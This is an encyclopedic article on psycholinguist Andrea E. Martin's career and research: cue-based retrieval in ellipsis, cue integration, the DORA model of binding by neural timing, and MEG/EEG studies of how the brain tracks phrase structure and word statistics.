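# Andrea E. Martin: career and research on language, the brain and neural networks

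## Training and early research on memory for sentences, 2004 to 2016

Andrea E. Martin is a psycholinguist, a scientist who studies the mental processes behind language. She leads the Language and Computation in Neural Systems group at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, and is a principal investigator at the Donders Centre for Cognitive Neuroimaging, also in Nijmegen. She is known for research on how the brain builds sentences out of words, for a proposal that it does so largely through the timing of neural activity, and for arguments about what can be concluded from similarities between artificial neural networks and brains.

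A few concepts recur in all of this work. A constituent is a group of words that acts as a unit in a sentence. In "the old dog slept", "the old dog" is a constituent because "it" can replace those three words, but "dog slept" is not. Compositionality means that an expression's meaning comes from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. For example, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. A system with this property keeps a role (the one who bites) separate from the word that fills it. Martin wrote in an earlier staff profile that no theory yet explained how the brain does this.

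A neural oscillation is a rhythmic rise and fall in the activity of groups of neurons. Researchers measure its frequency in hertz, or cycles per second. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond, so researchers can follow the response to each word while a volunteer listens to a story. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units whose connection strengths change with training. The large language models behind chatbots are one kind.

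Martin earned a BA in cognitive science at Hampshire College in Massachusetts in 2004, then an MA (2006) and a PhD in experimental psychology (2010) at New York University. Brian McElree, who studied how people retrieve things from memory, supervised the doctorate. The Max Planck Society lists Gary Marcus and Gregory Murphy among the members of the doctoral committee. Marcus is a psychologist known for arguing that neural networks need symbols to account for thought. Murphy had published a finding in 1985 that Martin reinterpreted in the doctoral research.

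### The ellipsis experiments

The thesis dealt with ellipsis, the omission of words that a reader understands anyway. In "The editor admired the author's writing, but the critics did not", nothing after "did not" names an action. The reader has to go back to the verb phrase "admired the author's writing", which linguists call the antecedent, and apply it to the critics. Such ellipsis is useful for studying memory because the reader has no sign in the first half of the sentence that the verb phrase will be needed again. A subject whose verb has not yet appeared might get special treatment in memory, but the verb phrase here is already complete by the comma.

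The reader might find the earlier verb phrase by searching the preceding material one constituent at a time, from the beginning or from the end, which would take longer the more material there is. The alternative is cue-based retrieval, the view that readers and listeners recover earlier words by matching their features. The gap after "did not" requires a verb phrase that could be true of critics. These requirements serve as cues, and whatever matches them in memory is retrieved directly, however many words ago it occurred. Psychologists call a memory that works this way content-addressable.

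Reading times cannot show whether readers search memory for an antecedent or retrieve it directly. Murphy found that people read more slowly when the antecedent is further away, which suggests a search. But people may also remember a distant antecedent less well, and readers who retrieve something vague, or nothing, take extra time to stop and reread. Martin and McElree (2008), in *A content-addressable pointer mechanism underlies comprehension of verb-phrase ellipsis*, therefore used the speed-accuracy tradeoff procedure, which measures how quickly people reach an interpretation separately from how often they reach one.

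Twenty-two native speakers of American English attended four one-hour sessions after 45 minutes of practice. Each sentence appeared on a screen phrase by phrase. The computer played 18 short tones, starting 300 milliseconds before the final phrase appeared and ending six seconds after it appeared. Participants had 200 milliseconds after each tone to indicate whether the sentence made sense. They could not know at the first tone, because the final phrase had not yet appeared, so they began by pressing "yes" and "no" together. They switched to one key once they could tell, and could change their answer afterward.

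Half the sentences were nonsensical because they had "the binding did not" in place of "the critics did not". A binding cannot admire anything, but participants could notice the problem only by retrieving "admired". Control sentences that ended "the binding did not last" kept participants from simply rejecting every inanimate subject.

For each tone Martin and McElree calculated *d*′ ("d-prime"), which compares how often participants accepted good sentences with how often they accepted bad ones. It is zero for guessing. Over time *d*′ stays at zero for a while, climbs, and levels off, and they fitted this shape with the curve

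$$d'(t) = \lambda\left(1 - e^{-\beta(t-\delta)}\right) \quad \text{for } t > \delta,$$

with *d*′ at zero before δ. Here λ is the asymptote, the level at which extra time stops helping, δ is the moment when accuracy first leaves zero, and β is the rate of the climb. A poorer memory lowers λ. A longer search makes δ later or β smaller.

To make the antecedent more distant, they put "everyone at the publishing house was shocked to hear that" before "the critics did not". People failed more often with distant antecedents; asymptotic accuracy was 3.06 for near antecedents and 2.52 for distant ones. When people succeeded, they were just as quick with either. Giving each condition its own rate or its own starting point described the data no better than using shared values (adjusted *R*² of .989 and .990, against .991), and individual participants showed no consistent trend.

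The loss of accuracy was reliable across participants but not across sentences (*p* = .81), so it might not generalize to other sentences. The claim about speed rests on finding no difference among 22 people, and a sample that size could miss a small one. An eye-tracking experiment in the same paper partly addresses both problems. Forty readers spent no longer on "did not" when the antecedent was distant, but they reread the antecedent's object ("the author's writing") for 225 milliseconds on average, compared with 119 when it was near, and this effect held across sentences.

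The remaining experiments tested whether readers copy the antecedent into the gap once they have retrieved it. If they do, a long antecedent should take longer to interpret than a short one. But "understood Rome's swift and brutal destruction of Carthage" took no longer than "understood Roman mythology". When the antecedent brought in another person, as in "hastily hired an inexperienced agent", accuracy fell from about 3.1 to 2.65, but speed stayed the same. Martin and McElree concluded that the gap works as a pointer, a link to a phrase already in memory. Murphy had reported slower reading after long antecedents, but *Filling the Silence*, a later article on ellipsis, recounts an objection from Michael Tanenhaus and Greg Carlson that those longer phrases were also more ambiguous.

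### Could readers still be searching?

In the 2008 study's sentences, the antecedent always came near the beginning. A reader searching forward from the first word would therefore reach it equally soon whatever followed, and Martin and McElree acknowledged that they could not fully rule out such a search. In *Memory operations that support language comprehension* (2009), they put distracting material either before the antecedent or between the antecedent and the gap. Material in between reduced accuracy more. Placement did not affect speed, although material before the antecedent should have slowed a forward search and material after it should have slowed a backward search.

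The main alternative explanation of these results is that readers do search, but only through the positions that grammar allows. This is harder to rule out than an unrestricted search because only one phrase qualified in the earlier experiments. A restricted search would have checked only that phrase and looked exactly like direct access.

Martin and McElree (2011), in *Direct-access retrieval during sentence comprehension*, replied with sluicing, a kind of ellipsis in which a question word stands for a whole clause. In "Michael slept and studied, but he didn't tell me what", the grammar makes both verbs available, though only "studied" goes with "what". A search guided by grammar now has two candidates to check, and swapping their order should change how long it takes. Seventeen participants went through the tone procedure with four versions, all of which ended "but he didn't tell me what":

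| Beginning of the sentence | Asymptote (*d*′) |
|---|---|
| In the morning, Michael studied | 3.23 |
| Michael studied in the morning | 3.03 |
| Michael slept and studied | 2.71 |
| Michael studied and slept | 1.89 |

Accuracy dropped sharply when "slept" came between "studied" and the gap. Speed did not differ reliably across the four. The verb that could not be the answer interfered with retrieval, but readers do not seem to have spent time considering it.

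Dillon and colleagues (2014), in *The structure-sensitivity of memory access*, pointed out that two verbs joined by "and" occupy similar places in the structure of a sentence, so the earlier experiment may have changed the verbs' order without changing their structural distance. They used the same procedure on the Mandarin word *ziji* ("self"), which can refer to someone in its own clause or in a higher one, and found slower processing when the antecedent was in the more distant clause. An eye-tracking study of sluicing, *Structure Modulates Similarity-Based Interference in Sluicing* (2015), also found that position affects how much similar phrases interfere with one another.

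For links between subjects and verbs, the evidence supports constant retrieval speed fairly well. *Poor readers' retrieval mechanism* (2015) found a fast speed when the verb directly followed its subject and a slower one otherwise, and the slower speed did not depend on how much material came in between. *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction* (2020) attributes the fast speed to attention, since the reader still has an adjacent subject in mind and need not retrieve it. The evidence on interference is more mixed. Standard cue-based models imply that a similar word elsewhere in a grammatical sentence should slow retrieval, but *Memory Retrieval in Online Sentence Parsing* cites many studies that found no such slowing and some that did.

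So the case against a word-by-word search looks strong, at least for English. The evidence does not establish the broader claim that people can access all the representations they form during comprehension equally quickly.

### San Sebastián and Edinburgh

From 2010 to 2012 Martin was a postdoctoral researcher at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language in San Sebastián, Spain, where she looked for signs of retrieval interference in the brain's electrical activity. Spanish is useful for this because its word for "another" takes the gender of the noun it stands for, so a shirt (*camiseta*) is *otra* and a dress (*vestido*) is *otro*. The ending is a retrieval cue that fits some nouns in a sentence and not others. In *Event-related brain potentials index cue-based retrieval interference during sentence comprehension* (2012), Martin, Nieuwland and Carreiras recorded the average electrical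 response to these words when the noun was missing, and interpreted the response as a sign of interference from other nouns.

Martin was then a lecturer in psychology at the University of Edinburgh from 2012 to 2017, where she led a research group funded by the Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder. Her website lists the award as a Future Research Leaders Fellowship and research grant, from 2013 to 2017, for a project on "brain-to-brain coupling" in dialogue. The project used sentence fragments, the short replies common in conversation, to study what two speakers represent jointly.

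Martin led the project "Integration of Information in Reading" with Patrick Sturt from 2017 to 2019, after she had joined the Max Planck Institute in Nijmegen. The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, funded it. Their papers with M. G. Cutter from those years and just after examine questions such as whether readers notice a clash of sounds between two words they have not yet looked at directly.

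### Cue integration

Cue-based retrieval attributes the difficulty of some sentences to interference in memory. Its best-known competitor attributes difficulty to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in context, which measures how unexpected the word is. In *Language Processing as Cue Integration*, Martin (2016) found both accounts incomplete, although she had spent her doctorate defending cue-based retrieval. Cue-based retrieval did not explain how people learn cues or what determines their weights. Surprisal predicted where readers would slow down but did not describe a mechanism. It also left its starting point unexplained, because people must already be able to recognise a structure to count how often it occurs.

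She looked for the missing mechanism in research on perception. Someone who knocks on a door sees the hand, hears the knock and feels the position of the arm, and perceives one event in one place. According to the perception literature, the brain first combines signals that carry different kinds of information, then integrates those that bear on the same property by weighting each according to its reliability. Martin took over the formula

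$$\hat{S} = \sum_i c_i\,\hat{r}_i, \qquad \hat{r}_i = \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},$$

where $\hat{S}$ is the estimate of what is out there, each $c_i$ is a cue, and its reliability $\hat{r}_i$ is the inverse of its variance. If sight has a variance of 1 and hearing a variance of 4, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25. Dividing by the total gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so when the two disagree about the location by 10 centimetres, the percept lands 2 centimetres from where sight puts it. The brain needs only two operations for this, summation and normalization (the division by a total), and neuroscientists have argued that both are standard computations of neural populations.

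Martin proposed that language works this way from the bottom up. Speech sounds are cues to syllables and word parts, which are cues to words, which are cues to phrases. For example, the sounds of "time" and "flies" activate the two words, which then activate the phrase "time flies". Higher levels can also feed back to lower ones. She divided a cue's reliability into two terms, one for how reliable it has been recently and one for how reliable it has been over the long run. In her account, interference occurs when the cues also match a competitor and activate it, and surprisal occurs when the listener relies too much on long-run reliability and too little on recent reliability.

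Prediction has a place in this scheme, but Martin doubted that it was the core of comprehension, because people understand sentences they did not expect. She also had some experimental reason for caution. In the same year, she, Aine Ito and Mante Nieuwland reported that they had failed to replicate a brain response that others had taken as evidence that readers predict the form of upcoming words.

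Martin's proposal did not include a simulation, and it defines a cue so broadly (any internal representation with a statistical relation to something relevant for language) that it is hard to see what result would count against it. It also has trouble with compositionality, because a weighted sum of cues for "dog", "bit" and "man" is the same whether the dog or the man did the biting. Martin saw a version of this problem and suggested giving grammatical cues more weight, but weight alone does not attach a word to a role. For how people might learn structured relations, she pointed to DORA, a computer model by Leonidas Doumas and colleagues that keeps roles apart by when its units fire. Other researchers had shown that neural oscillations align with the rhythm of speech, and Martin left it to future experiments to test whether those oscillations also carry the cues and their reliabilities.

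## A theory of how neurons could build sentence structure, 2016 to 2020

In September 2016 Martin joined Antje Meyer's Psychology of Language department at the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics. According to the Max Planck Society, she started as a staff scientist and became a senior investigator in 2018. She and Leonidas Doumas, a colleague at Edinburgh and the developer of DORA, published their first conference paper on sentence structure in 2016.

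In 2017 the Dutch research council NWO awarded Martin a Vidi, a grant for researchers building up their own group. The project was "The rhythms of computation: A combinatorial mechanism for language production and comprehension". In an institute profile, Martin said it aimed to develop a core model of how people combine words, and to test whether the same mechanism serves both speaking and understanding. The funding began in 2019, and the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics also lists an Aspasia grant from NWO that year.

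### Keeping a word apart from its role

The weighted sum in Martin's 2016 proposal could not attach a word to a role. A single unit for "dog as biter" could, but nothing in that unit would connect it to "dog as bitten", so a network would have to learn the word again for every role.

A network can also combine a word with its role by multiplication. If a vector *f* represents the word and a vector *r* the role, their outer product *fr*ᵀ is a grid of numbers that represents the word in that role. Martin and Doumas (2017), in *A mechanism for the cortical computation of hierarchical linguistic structure*, rejected this option because many pairs of vectors have the same product, so the network cannot recover the original pair. This is true if the network has only the product, since doubling *f* and halving *r* leaves it unchanged. But their objection is weaker than they made it sound, because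 a network that still has *r* can recover the word by computing (*fr*ᵀ)*r* = *f*(*r*ᵀ*r*), which is *f* times a known number.

They preferred to use the timing of firing to bind a role to its filler. Older models had made both fire at the same moment, but if the same pool of features describes roles and fillers, simultaneous firing blends them into a single pattern. In DORA, the role and its filler fire one directly after the other.

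### How DORA works

DORA (Discovery of Relations by Analogy) is a symbolic-connectionist model, a network of neuron-like units designed to represent roles and their fillers separately, as symbolic systems do. Doumas and colleagues originally built it to explain how people learn relations such as "above" and reason by analogy, not how they process language.

The bottom layer consists of feature units, which might stand for "animal" or "has teeth". In the next layer, each unit stands for one word or one role and connects to the features that describe it. A third layer has a unit for each pairing of a role with its filler. At the top, one unit stands for the whole proposition. With a new word or role firing every quarter of a second, "dog bites man" runs like this:

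| Layer | 0–250 ms | 250–500 ms | 500–750 ms | 750–1,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles and words | biter | dog | bitten | man |
| Pairings | biter + dog | biter + dog | bitten + man | bitten + man |
| Proposition | bites (dog, man) | bites (dog, man) | bites (dog, man) | bites (dog, man) |

Inhibition makes the units take turns. Units in the same layer suppress one another, and each unit above the features has an inhibitor that accumulates input and switches the unit off at a threshold. When the pairing unit "biter + dog" becomes active, it excites both "biter" and "dog", which compete. Random noise makes one of them, say "biter", slightly more active, and it suppresses "dog". Then the inhibitor of "biter" reaches its threshold and switches "biter" off, so "dog" becomes active. Soon afterward the pairing unit's own inhibitor switches it off, and "bitten + man" becomes active.

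In "man bites dog" the same four units fire in the second layer, with the same features, but "man" now fires next to "biter", and "dog" next to "bitten". Since "dog" also comes just before "bitten" in the table, the order of firing alone would be ambiguous. The pairing units remove the ambiguity because the switch from one to the other falls between "dog" and "bitten" in the table.

The layers run at different speeds because their inhibitors take different amounts of time to reach threshold. In the simplest case, an inhibitor that gathers input at a steady rate *I* and has a threshold θ lets its partner fire for time θ/*I*. If the inhibitors of word units have half the threshold of those of pairing units, the word units take turns twice as fast.

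DORA can learn its roles from examples. It starts with objects described by lists of features and compares two of them. Features the objects share receive about twice as much input as the rest, so they become about twice as active. A spare unit then strengthens its connections to the most active features and comes to represent what the two objects have in common. DORA represents a relation between two things as a linked pair of such units. For "above", one unit represents "higher" for one object and the other represents "lower" for the second object.

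### Simulating a listening experiment

The test case for language was an experiment that Nai Ding and colleagues had published in 2016. They played synthesized speech at a constant four syllables a second in Mandarin, and slightly slower in English. Some sequences were unconnected words, like "walk egg nine house". In others, each pair of syllables made a phrase, or each group of four made a sentence, like "new plans gave hope". At four syllables a second, a four-syllable sentence lasted one second and had two phrases, so syllables occurred at 4 Hz, phrases at 2 Hz and sentences at 1 Hz.

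MEG recordings of listeners' brain activity showed peaks at 1, 2 and 4 Hz for sentences. The 1 Hz peak disappeared for phrases that did not form sentences, and only the 4 Hz peak remained for unconnected syllables. The sound had no energy peak at 1 or 2 Hz. Mandarin speakers showed stronger slow responses to phrases and sentences, but English speakers who could not understand the Mandarin sequences did not.

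Martin and Doumas gave DORA the English sentences, such as "fun games waste time". They first put the sentences into the model, which formed structures for them and stored these in memory. Then they activated the features of each word in turn for 110 steps of the simulation and counted how often units fired. DORA showed the same pattern as the listeners:

| Material | Peaks in DORA's activity |
|---|---|
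| Sentences | 1, 2 and 4 Hz |
| Phrases only | 2 and 4 Hz |
| Word lists | 4 Hz |
| "Jabberwocky" (grammatical, but the words make no sense together) | 1, 2 and 4 Hz |

There were no brain recordings to compare with the last condition. DORA's rhythm did not differ between ordinary and Jabberwocky sentences, but ordinary sentences activated more of the units stored in its memory, about 71 on average over 100 runs, compared with about 32 for Jabberwocky sentences.

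For comparison they trained a recurrent neural network, an older kind of artificial neural network that reads one word at a time and carries a summary of the earlier words forward. Its internal state at word *t* was

$$s_t = \tanh(Ux_t + Ws_{t-1}),$$

where *x*ₜ is the current word, *s*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state, and *U* and *W* are connection strengths set by training. The network learned to predict every next word in its sentences perfectly. Martin and Doumas then looked for internal units that were consistently active at one of the rates. For the sentences they found five out of 50 at 4 Hz and none at 1 or 2 Hz. For the phrases they found one unit at 2 Hz, although their discussion treats the result as no evidence of structure at all.

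They concluded that processing words in sequence is not enough to produce the human 1-2-4 Hz pattern, which in their view requires a hierarchy of representations. They also concluded that a network needs binding by timing to produce any oscillation at all. Because DORA's slow rhythms reflect the building of phrases and sentences, they argued that the brain's do too. This argument infers similar mechanisms from similar signals, a kind of inference that Martin later examined more critically with Olivia Guest.

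The simulation shows that a network of this kind can produce the pattern without being redesigned for language, but it is weaker evidence that the brain works the same way. DORA had the sentence structures in memory before the test began, and a layer whose units stay on for two words will peak at half the word rate. Martin and Doumas wrote that the presentation rate largely shaped the frequencies, and that DORA does not model parsing (working out a sentence's structure from its words) or cortical circuits.

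The comparison was also uneven. They measured the rhythm of DORA's firing as a whole, but in the recurrent network they looked for single units above a fixed level of activity, which would miss a rhythm spread thinly over many units.

DORA's pairings also don't quite match English phrases, because "biter + dog" joins a role to a noun, while "fun games" joins two words. Martin and Doumas therefore represented "fun games" as a small proposition inside the larger one. They left a general translation between DORA's code and natural language to future work.

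### From a network to a theory of the brain

In *A Compositional Neural Architecture for Language* (2020), Martin tried to restate these ideas in the terms neuroscientists use for the senses and movement, such as the neural trajectory. If each axis of a space gives the firing rate of one neuron, the state of a population of neurons is a point in that space, and its activity over time traces a path. Martin proposed that understanding a sentence is a path of this kind. It begins in a region of the space that reflects the sound and passes through regions that reflect speech sounds, words, phrases and finally the whole sentence. On this account, knowledge of grammar is the set of possible paths.

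Martin proposed that activity moves from one region to the next through gain modulation, in which one signal turns a neuron's response to another signal up or down. Neuroscientists already use gain modulation to explain how the brain converts the position of an object's image on the retina into a position the hand can reach for. In the standard formula, a neuron's response is *f*(*x*)*g*(*y*), where *x* might be the position of the image on the retina and *y* the direction of gaze. In Martin's theory, *x* comes from the speech and *y* from what the listener knows about the language.

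Martin used the sentence "Time flies like an arrow" as an example. The sound activates candidate syllables, and stored knowledge of words amplifies the candidates that fit. The word "time" becomes active and then inhibits the syllable that led to it. After "flies", the same process at the next level produces the phrase "time flies", which inhibits its two words. At every level, the current state also biases the response to the next sound. Prediction therefore needs no separate mechanism, which fits her earlier doubts about its importance.

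One of the theory's less distinctive predictions is that slow brain activity should become stronger and better synchronized as a phrase or sentence builds up. Martin noted that several studies had already reported this. Her predictions about speaking were more specific. The structure of a phrase should be detectable earlier in a speaker's brain than in a listener's, because the speaker starts from the meaning. Someone preparing to say "coffee" should at first have more trouble with "tea" than with "coffin", while a listener should show the reverse.

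DORA combines words by adding their patterns and keeps them apart by timing, so the brain's response to "green tea" should be the sum of its responses to "green" and "tea". She described this prediction as unique to the theory. A theory that binds by multiplication predicts an interaction between the two responses instead. In principle, an experimenter could test this by recording responses to the words separately and together.

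It is unclear how this prediction fits with gain modulation, whose standard formula is a product. Martin's outline of the algorithm calls for "nonlinear additive gain modulation", which suggests a compromise, but the outline doesn't define the term. The outline is pseudocode, a list of steps in words, and Martin did not run it as a program. She wrote that the way units combine through gain modulation over time was hypothetical and needed testing. She also said she had no satisfying account of learning, and again pointed to DORA for one. Nobody knew, she added, whether addition was enough for the meanings of natural language. So in 2020 the theory had a working model of binding by timing, but only a sketch of the path from sound to sentence. Martin lists a 2022 preprint with Karthikeya Kaushik that offers a mathematical model of that path, from syllable to sentence.

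### New games and new phrases

If DORA represents relations separately from the things they relate, it should be able to apply what it has learned to unfamiliar things. Doumas, Puebla and Martin (2018) tested this with two video games in *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning*. In Breakout, a paddle at the bottom of the screen moves sideways and hits a ball at blocks. In Pong, two paddles move up and down and hit a ball past each other. DORA learned relations from Breakout, learned to play it by trial and error, and then played Pong without further training. A rule such as "move toward the ball" doesn't depend on pixels or a particular direction, so it can apply in both games.

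The full version, *A theory of relation learning and cross-domain generalization* (Doumas, Puebla and colleagues, 2022), appeared four years later and presented such transfer as a case of reasoning by analogy. According to a summary in *Learning Relational Rules from Rewards* (Puebla and Doumas, 2022), the model could also learn relations from still pictures of objects and use them in Breakout.

The preprint contrasted DORA with the deep networks of 2018, which had to be retrained for each new game. But the networks that had mastered Atari games worked from the pixels, whereas DORA relied on a separate program that found the edges in each image and supplied it with objects and their size, position and color. The preprint calls this program a "massive oversimplification of human vision".

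Martin's group made a similar comparison for language. In 2021 Coopmans, de Hoop and colleagues, in *Structure-(in)dependent Interpretation of Phrases in Humans and LSTMs*, asked what "second blue ball" means when someone points to a row of colored shapes. It could mean the second of the blue balls, which treats "blue ball" as a constituent, or the ball that is both blue and in second place, which applies each word separately. People overwhelmingly chose the first reading. The group then gave the task to an LSTM, a recurrent network with a better memory for earlier input.

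When every training example required the first reading, the LSTM learned it almost perfectly from about 700 examples. When the examples fitted both readings, it chose the second in 81 percent of the test trials that had a target, and never chose the first. When half the examples were ambiguous and half were clear, it chose the first reading only 13 percent of the time.

It also generalized poorly. After training without the color red, it did no better than chance on phrases with "red". If it had seen "third", "red" and "ball" but never all three together, it beat chance only when its input included information about which words occur in similar contexts, and then it was right just 29 percent of the time.

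The participants had spoken their language since childhood, whereas the LSTM's entire training was at most 1,000 examples. The result therefore shows that this network had no built-in preference for constituents, but not whether people are born with one or learn it from experience.

These findings apply to the networks of their time. Coopmans and colleagues had cited earlier work by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni on such failures. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a standard transformer, the type of network behind large language models, could combine familiar words in new ways about as systematically as people after training on a long series of small invented languages. Today's large language models routinely handle new combinations like "third red ball", and they can write a program that plays Pong when given a description of the rules. Poor generalization is no longer a good argument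 that neural networks need DORA's kind of structure, but this does not settle whether the brain uses such structure.

### Does the brain bind by timing?

One objection is that taking turns uses up time. "Dog bites man" has two pairings and takes one second at the pace in the table. "The girl who saw the dog bite the man gave the vet her number" has many more, and each needs its own turn. Martin and Doumas answer that timing binds roles to fillers only while the sentence is in the focus of attention. The pairing units are enough for long-term storage, because role and filler need not stay separate in a memory that is not in use. This solves the problem for memory, but a listener still has to interpret the long sentence as it arrives.

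A more basic objection is that the match with brain recordings does not show that neurons bind anything by timing. Frank and Yang (2018), in *Lexical representation explains cortical entrainment during speech comprehension*, obtained nearly the same peaks from a model that never combines words. They replaced each word with a list of about 300 numbers reflecting the contexts in which it usually occurs. In the English sentences, a noun comes every second word and a verb every fourth, so the numbers repeat at the phrase and sentence rates by themselves. Ten Oever, Kaushik and Martin (2022), in *Inferring the nature of linguistic computations in the brain*, accepted that both kinds of model predict the peaks, and the group continued the dispute over phrase-rate tracking with later recordings.

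Martin's 2020 article also left open whether neural oscillations do the computing or are only a visible by-product of it. She doubted that the brain has a special oscillator for phrases, and thought that slow rhythms more likely reflect how widely the cooperating groups of neurons are spread. Her theory does not depend on a particular frequency or a particular neural mechanism for gain modulation.

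It does depend on neurons at different levels firing out of step. Martin and Doumas had predicted in 2017 that groups of neurons representing syllables, words and phrases would desynchronize from one another during comprehension. This prediction allows a more direct test than the peaks do, because it concerns the timing between groups as well as the rate at which each one repeats. But they could not yet say when in a sentence the effect should be strongest, or which measure of brain activity would show it best.

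## The Nijmegen group and its brain recordings, 2020 to 2026

Martin became a Max Planck Research Group Leader in 2019 and set up the Language and Computation in Neural Systems group. The group works at both the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and Radboud University's Donders Centre. In May 2025 the institute's *People* page listed three postdoctoral researchers in the group (Cas Coopmans, Anna Mai and Jinbiao Yang), five doctoral students and a visiting doctoral student.

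The Max Planck Society funded the group from 2020 as an independent research group, for a term due to end in 2025. In March 2021 the society chose Martin for its Lise Meitner Excellence Programme, and the group became a Lise Meitner group. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics gives the Lise Meitner term as 2021 to 2026 and lists no later Max Planck funding. The group, Language and Computation in Neural Systems, was still hiring in 2026, when its *Join the lab* page advertised a postdoctoral position with a deadline of 12 June.

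Its other main source of money is DYNALANG, a Consolidator Grant from the European Research Council (ERC) that runs from 2025 to 2029. Radboud University's *Structure vs statistics* puts the grant at €2 million and says Martin planned to hire two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. The project addresses an old dispute over whether people process language mainly through its structure (grammar) or its statistics (how probable words are in context). According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, DYNALANG's hypothesis is that the two support each other. The group plans to study four very different languages using MEG and dual electroencephalography, which records electrical activity from the scalps of two people at once. This lets it study conversation and gesture as well as listening and speaking. It wants to use the recordings to build "manifold" models, which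 describe the activity of many neurons as movement through a space with few dimensions, much like the paths in Martin's 2020 theory.

### What produces phrase-rate tracking?

Frank and Yang objected that nouns recurring at every second word, as in "dry fur rubs skin", could produce phrase-rate tracking by themselves. To separate this explanation from one based on phrases, an experimenter needs stimuli that have either phrases or regularly repeating kinds of words, but not both.

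In *Structural and sequential regularities modulate phrase-rate neural tracking*, Zhao, Martin and Coopmans (2024) used Mandarin, which allows some adverbs before the verb and others after it. They recruited 22 native speakers and analysed electroencephalography (EEG) recordings from 20. The participants heard two one-syllable words a second, so any two-word phrases came once a second. The researchers measured phase coherence, which is high when the once-per-second component of brain activity is at the same point in its cycle at the same moment in every trial.

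| Sequence | Example (word by word) | Phrases? | Kind of word repeats every second? | Phrase-rate peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, noun | feed fish | Yes | Yes | Yes (*p* < .001) |
| Verb, adverb | send outwards | Yes | Yes | Yes (*p* = .002) |
| Verb and adverb in varying order | again do; state clearly | Yes | No | Yes (*p* = .044) |
| Noun, random word | electricity fake | No | Yes | Yes (*p* = .043) |
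| Random words | down talk | No | No | No |
| Verbs only | get listen | No | No | No |

The third row is a problem for Frank and Yang's explanation, and the fourth for the view that only phrases matter. Zhao and colleagues therefore concluded that the brain tracks both kinds of regularity. But the two conditions that distinguish the explanations gave the weakest results, with p-values just below the usual threshold of .05.

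The evidence for an effect of phrases is stronger than the evidence for an effect of repetition. Adding phrases raised coherence whether or not a kind of word repeated. Repetition alone did not reliably raise coherence above the level for random words (*p* = .14), and a second measure, the strength of the rhythm, showed no peak for nouns paired with random words. However, Mandarin restricts which adverbs can follow a verb more tightly than which can precede one, so the first and second words in the third row may have differed in meaning on average. The team did not test this by running Frank and Yang's model on these sequences.

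Listeners might also pick up on how often one word follows another. In an experiment by Fan Bai, Dutch speakers who knew no Chinese came to track two-syllable Chinese words simply because their syllables kept occurring together. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation and found no relation between such probabilities and coherence (*p* = .92), but their test was weak because it used only one average probability for each of three conditions.

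Results from other laboratories don't settle the matter. In 2021 Burroughs and colleagues found phrase-rate tracking for mixed English phrases with no regular pattern of nouns or verbs, which also counts against Frank and Yang. In 2022 Lo and colleagues found no phrase-rate tracking when they reversed the words within phrases ("fur dry skin rubs"), although the nouns still repeated. This conflicts with the fourth row of the table, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reversal broke up some of the Chinese nouns and verbs. Glushko and colleagues attribute part of the effect to prosody, the rhythm and melody that listeners hear or imagine in speech. Prosody does not easily explain why verb-noun phrases produced higher coherence than verb-adverb phrases, since both are pairs of words. It could still explain why phrases produce a peak at all, if people silently group words into pairs whenever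 the pairs make sense.

### Predicting brain activity from a story

Phrases in ordinary speech vary in length and have no fixed rate, so for stories the group uses regression. The researchers give each word a number for each property of interest and test whether these numbers help to predict the MEG signal. The model is

$$y(t) = \sum_j \sum_\tau \beta_j(\tau)\, x_j(t-\tau) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where *y*(*t*) is the signal at one sensor at time *t*, *x*ⱼ is one of the predictors, and ε is whatever the model does not explain. A predictor such as surprisal is zero except at the start of each word, where it takes that word's value. The weight β(τ) is the size of the response after a delay τ. If the weight for surprisal at 300 milliseconds is 2, a word with a surprisal of 3 adds 6 to the signal 300 milliseconds after it begins. Responses to neighbouring words overlap, and the model adds them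 up. The curve of weights over all delays is the temporal response function.

With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5. Entropy is the expected surprisal of the next word, so it measures the listener's uncertainty before the word arrives. Both are calculated with a language model. The simplest predictor for structure is the number of constituents a word completes. In "the old dog slept", "dog" completes "the old dog", while "slept" completes the verb phrase and the whole sentence.

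The researchers estimate the weights on part of the recording, use them to predict the rest, and correlate the prediction with what the sensors measured. They accept a predictor only if adding it improves this correlation beyond what control predictors such as loudness and word onsets achieve. They can check this by shuffling the predictor's values among the words while keeping the words' timing the same. The shuffled predictor has the same number of weights to fit, so any advantage of the real one must come from matching the right values to the right words.

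### Do structure and statistics each add something?

Weissbart and Martin (2024), in *The structure and statistics of language jointly shape cross-frequency neural dynamics*, recorded the brain activity of 25 Dutch speakers as they listened to 49 minutes of stories by Andersen and the Brothers Grimm, and to 21 minutes of stories in French, which none of them spoke fluently. The study used two statistical predictors, surprisal and entropy from GPT-2, a transformer language model released in 2019. It also used two structural predictors, the number of constituents completed at each word and the word's depth in the sentence structure.

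Each pair improved the prediction beyond loudness and word onsets, and all four predictors together did better than either pair. This held in all four frequency bands they analysed, from slow delta activity (0.5 to 4 Hz) to fast gamma activity (30 to 80 Hz). Structure had an advantage over statistics only in the delta band. Slow brain activity followed the loudness of the French stories more closely than that of the Dutch ones, so following the sound of speech does not show that a listener understands it.

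The two pairs of predictors do not cleanly separate structure from statistics. Weissbart and Martin note that GPT-2 picks up some grammar in learning to predict words, so its surprisal values partly reflect structure. Surprisal and entropy also capture only part of what GPT-2 computes about a word, so when the structural predictors improve on them, the gain may come from information that GPT-2 computed but these two measures leave out.

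Weissbart and Martin also examined phase-amplitude coupling, in which the strength of a fast rhythm depends on where a slow rhythm is in its cycle. All four predictors affected the coupling between delta and beta (15 to 25 Hz) activity, but only entropy and the number of completed constituents affected the coupling between theta (4 to 8 Hz) and gamma activity. They propose that such coupling helps bind words into larger units. These results are related to the 2017 prediction that neurons representing syllables, words and phrases fire out of step, but they do not test it, because fast and slow activity at a sensor need not correspond to lower and higher levels of a sentence.

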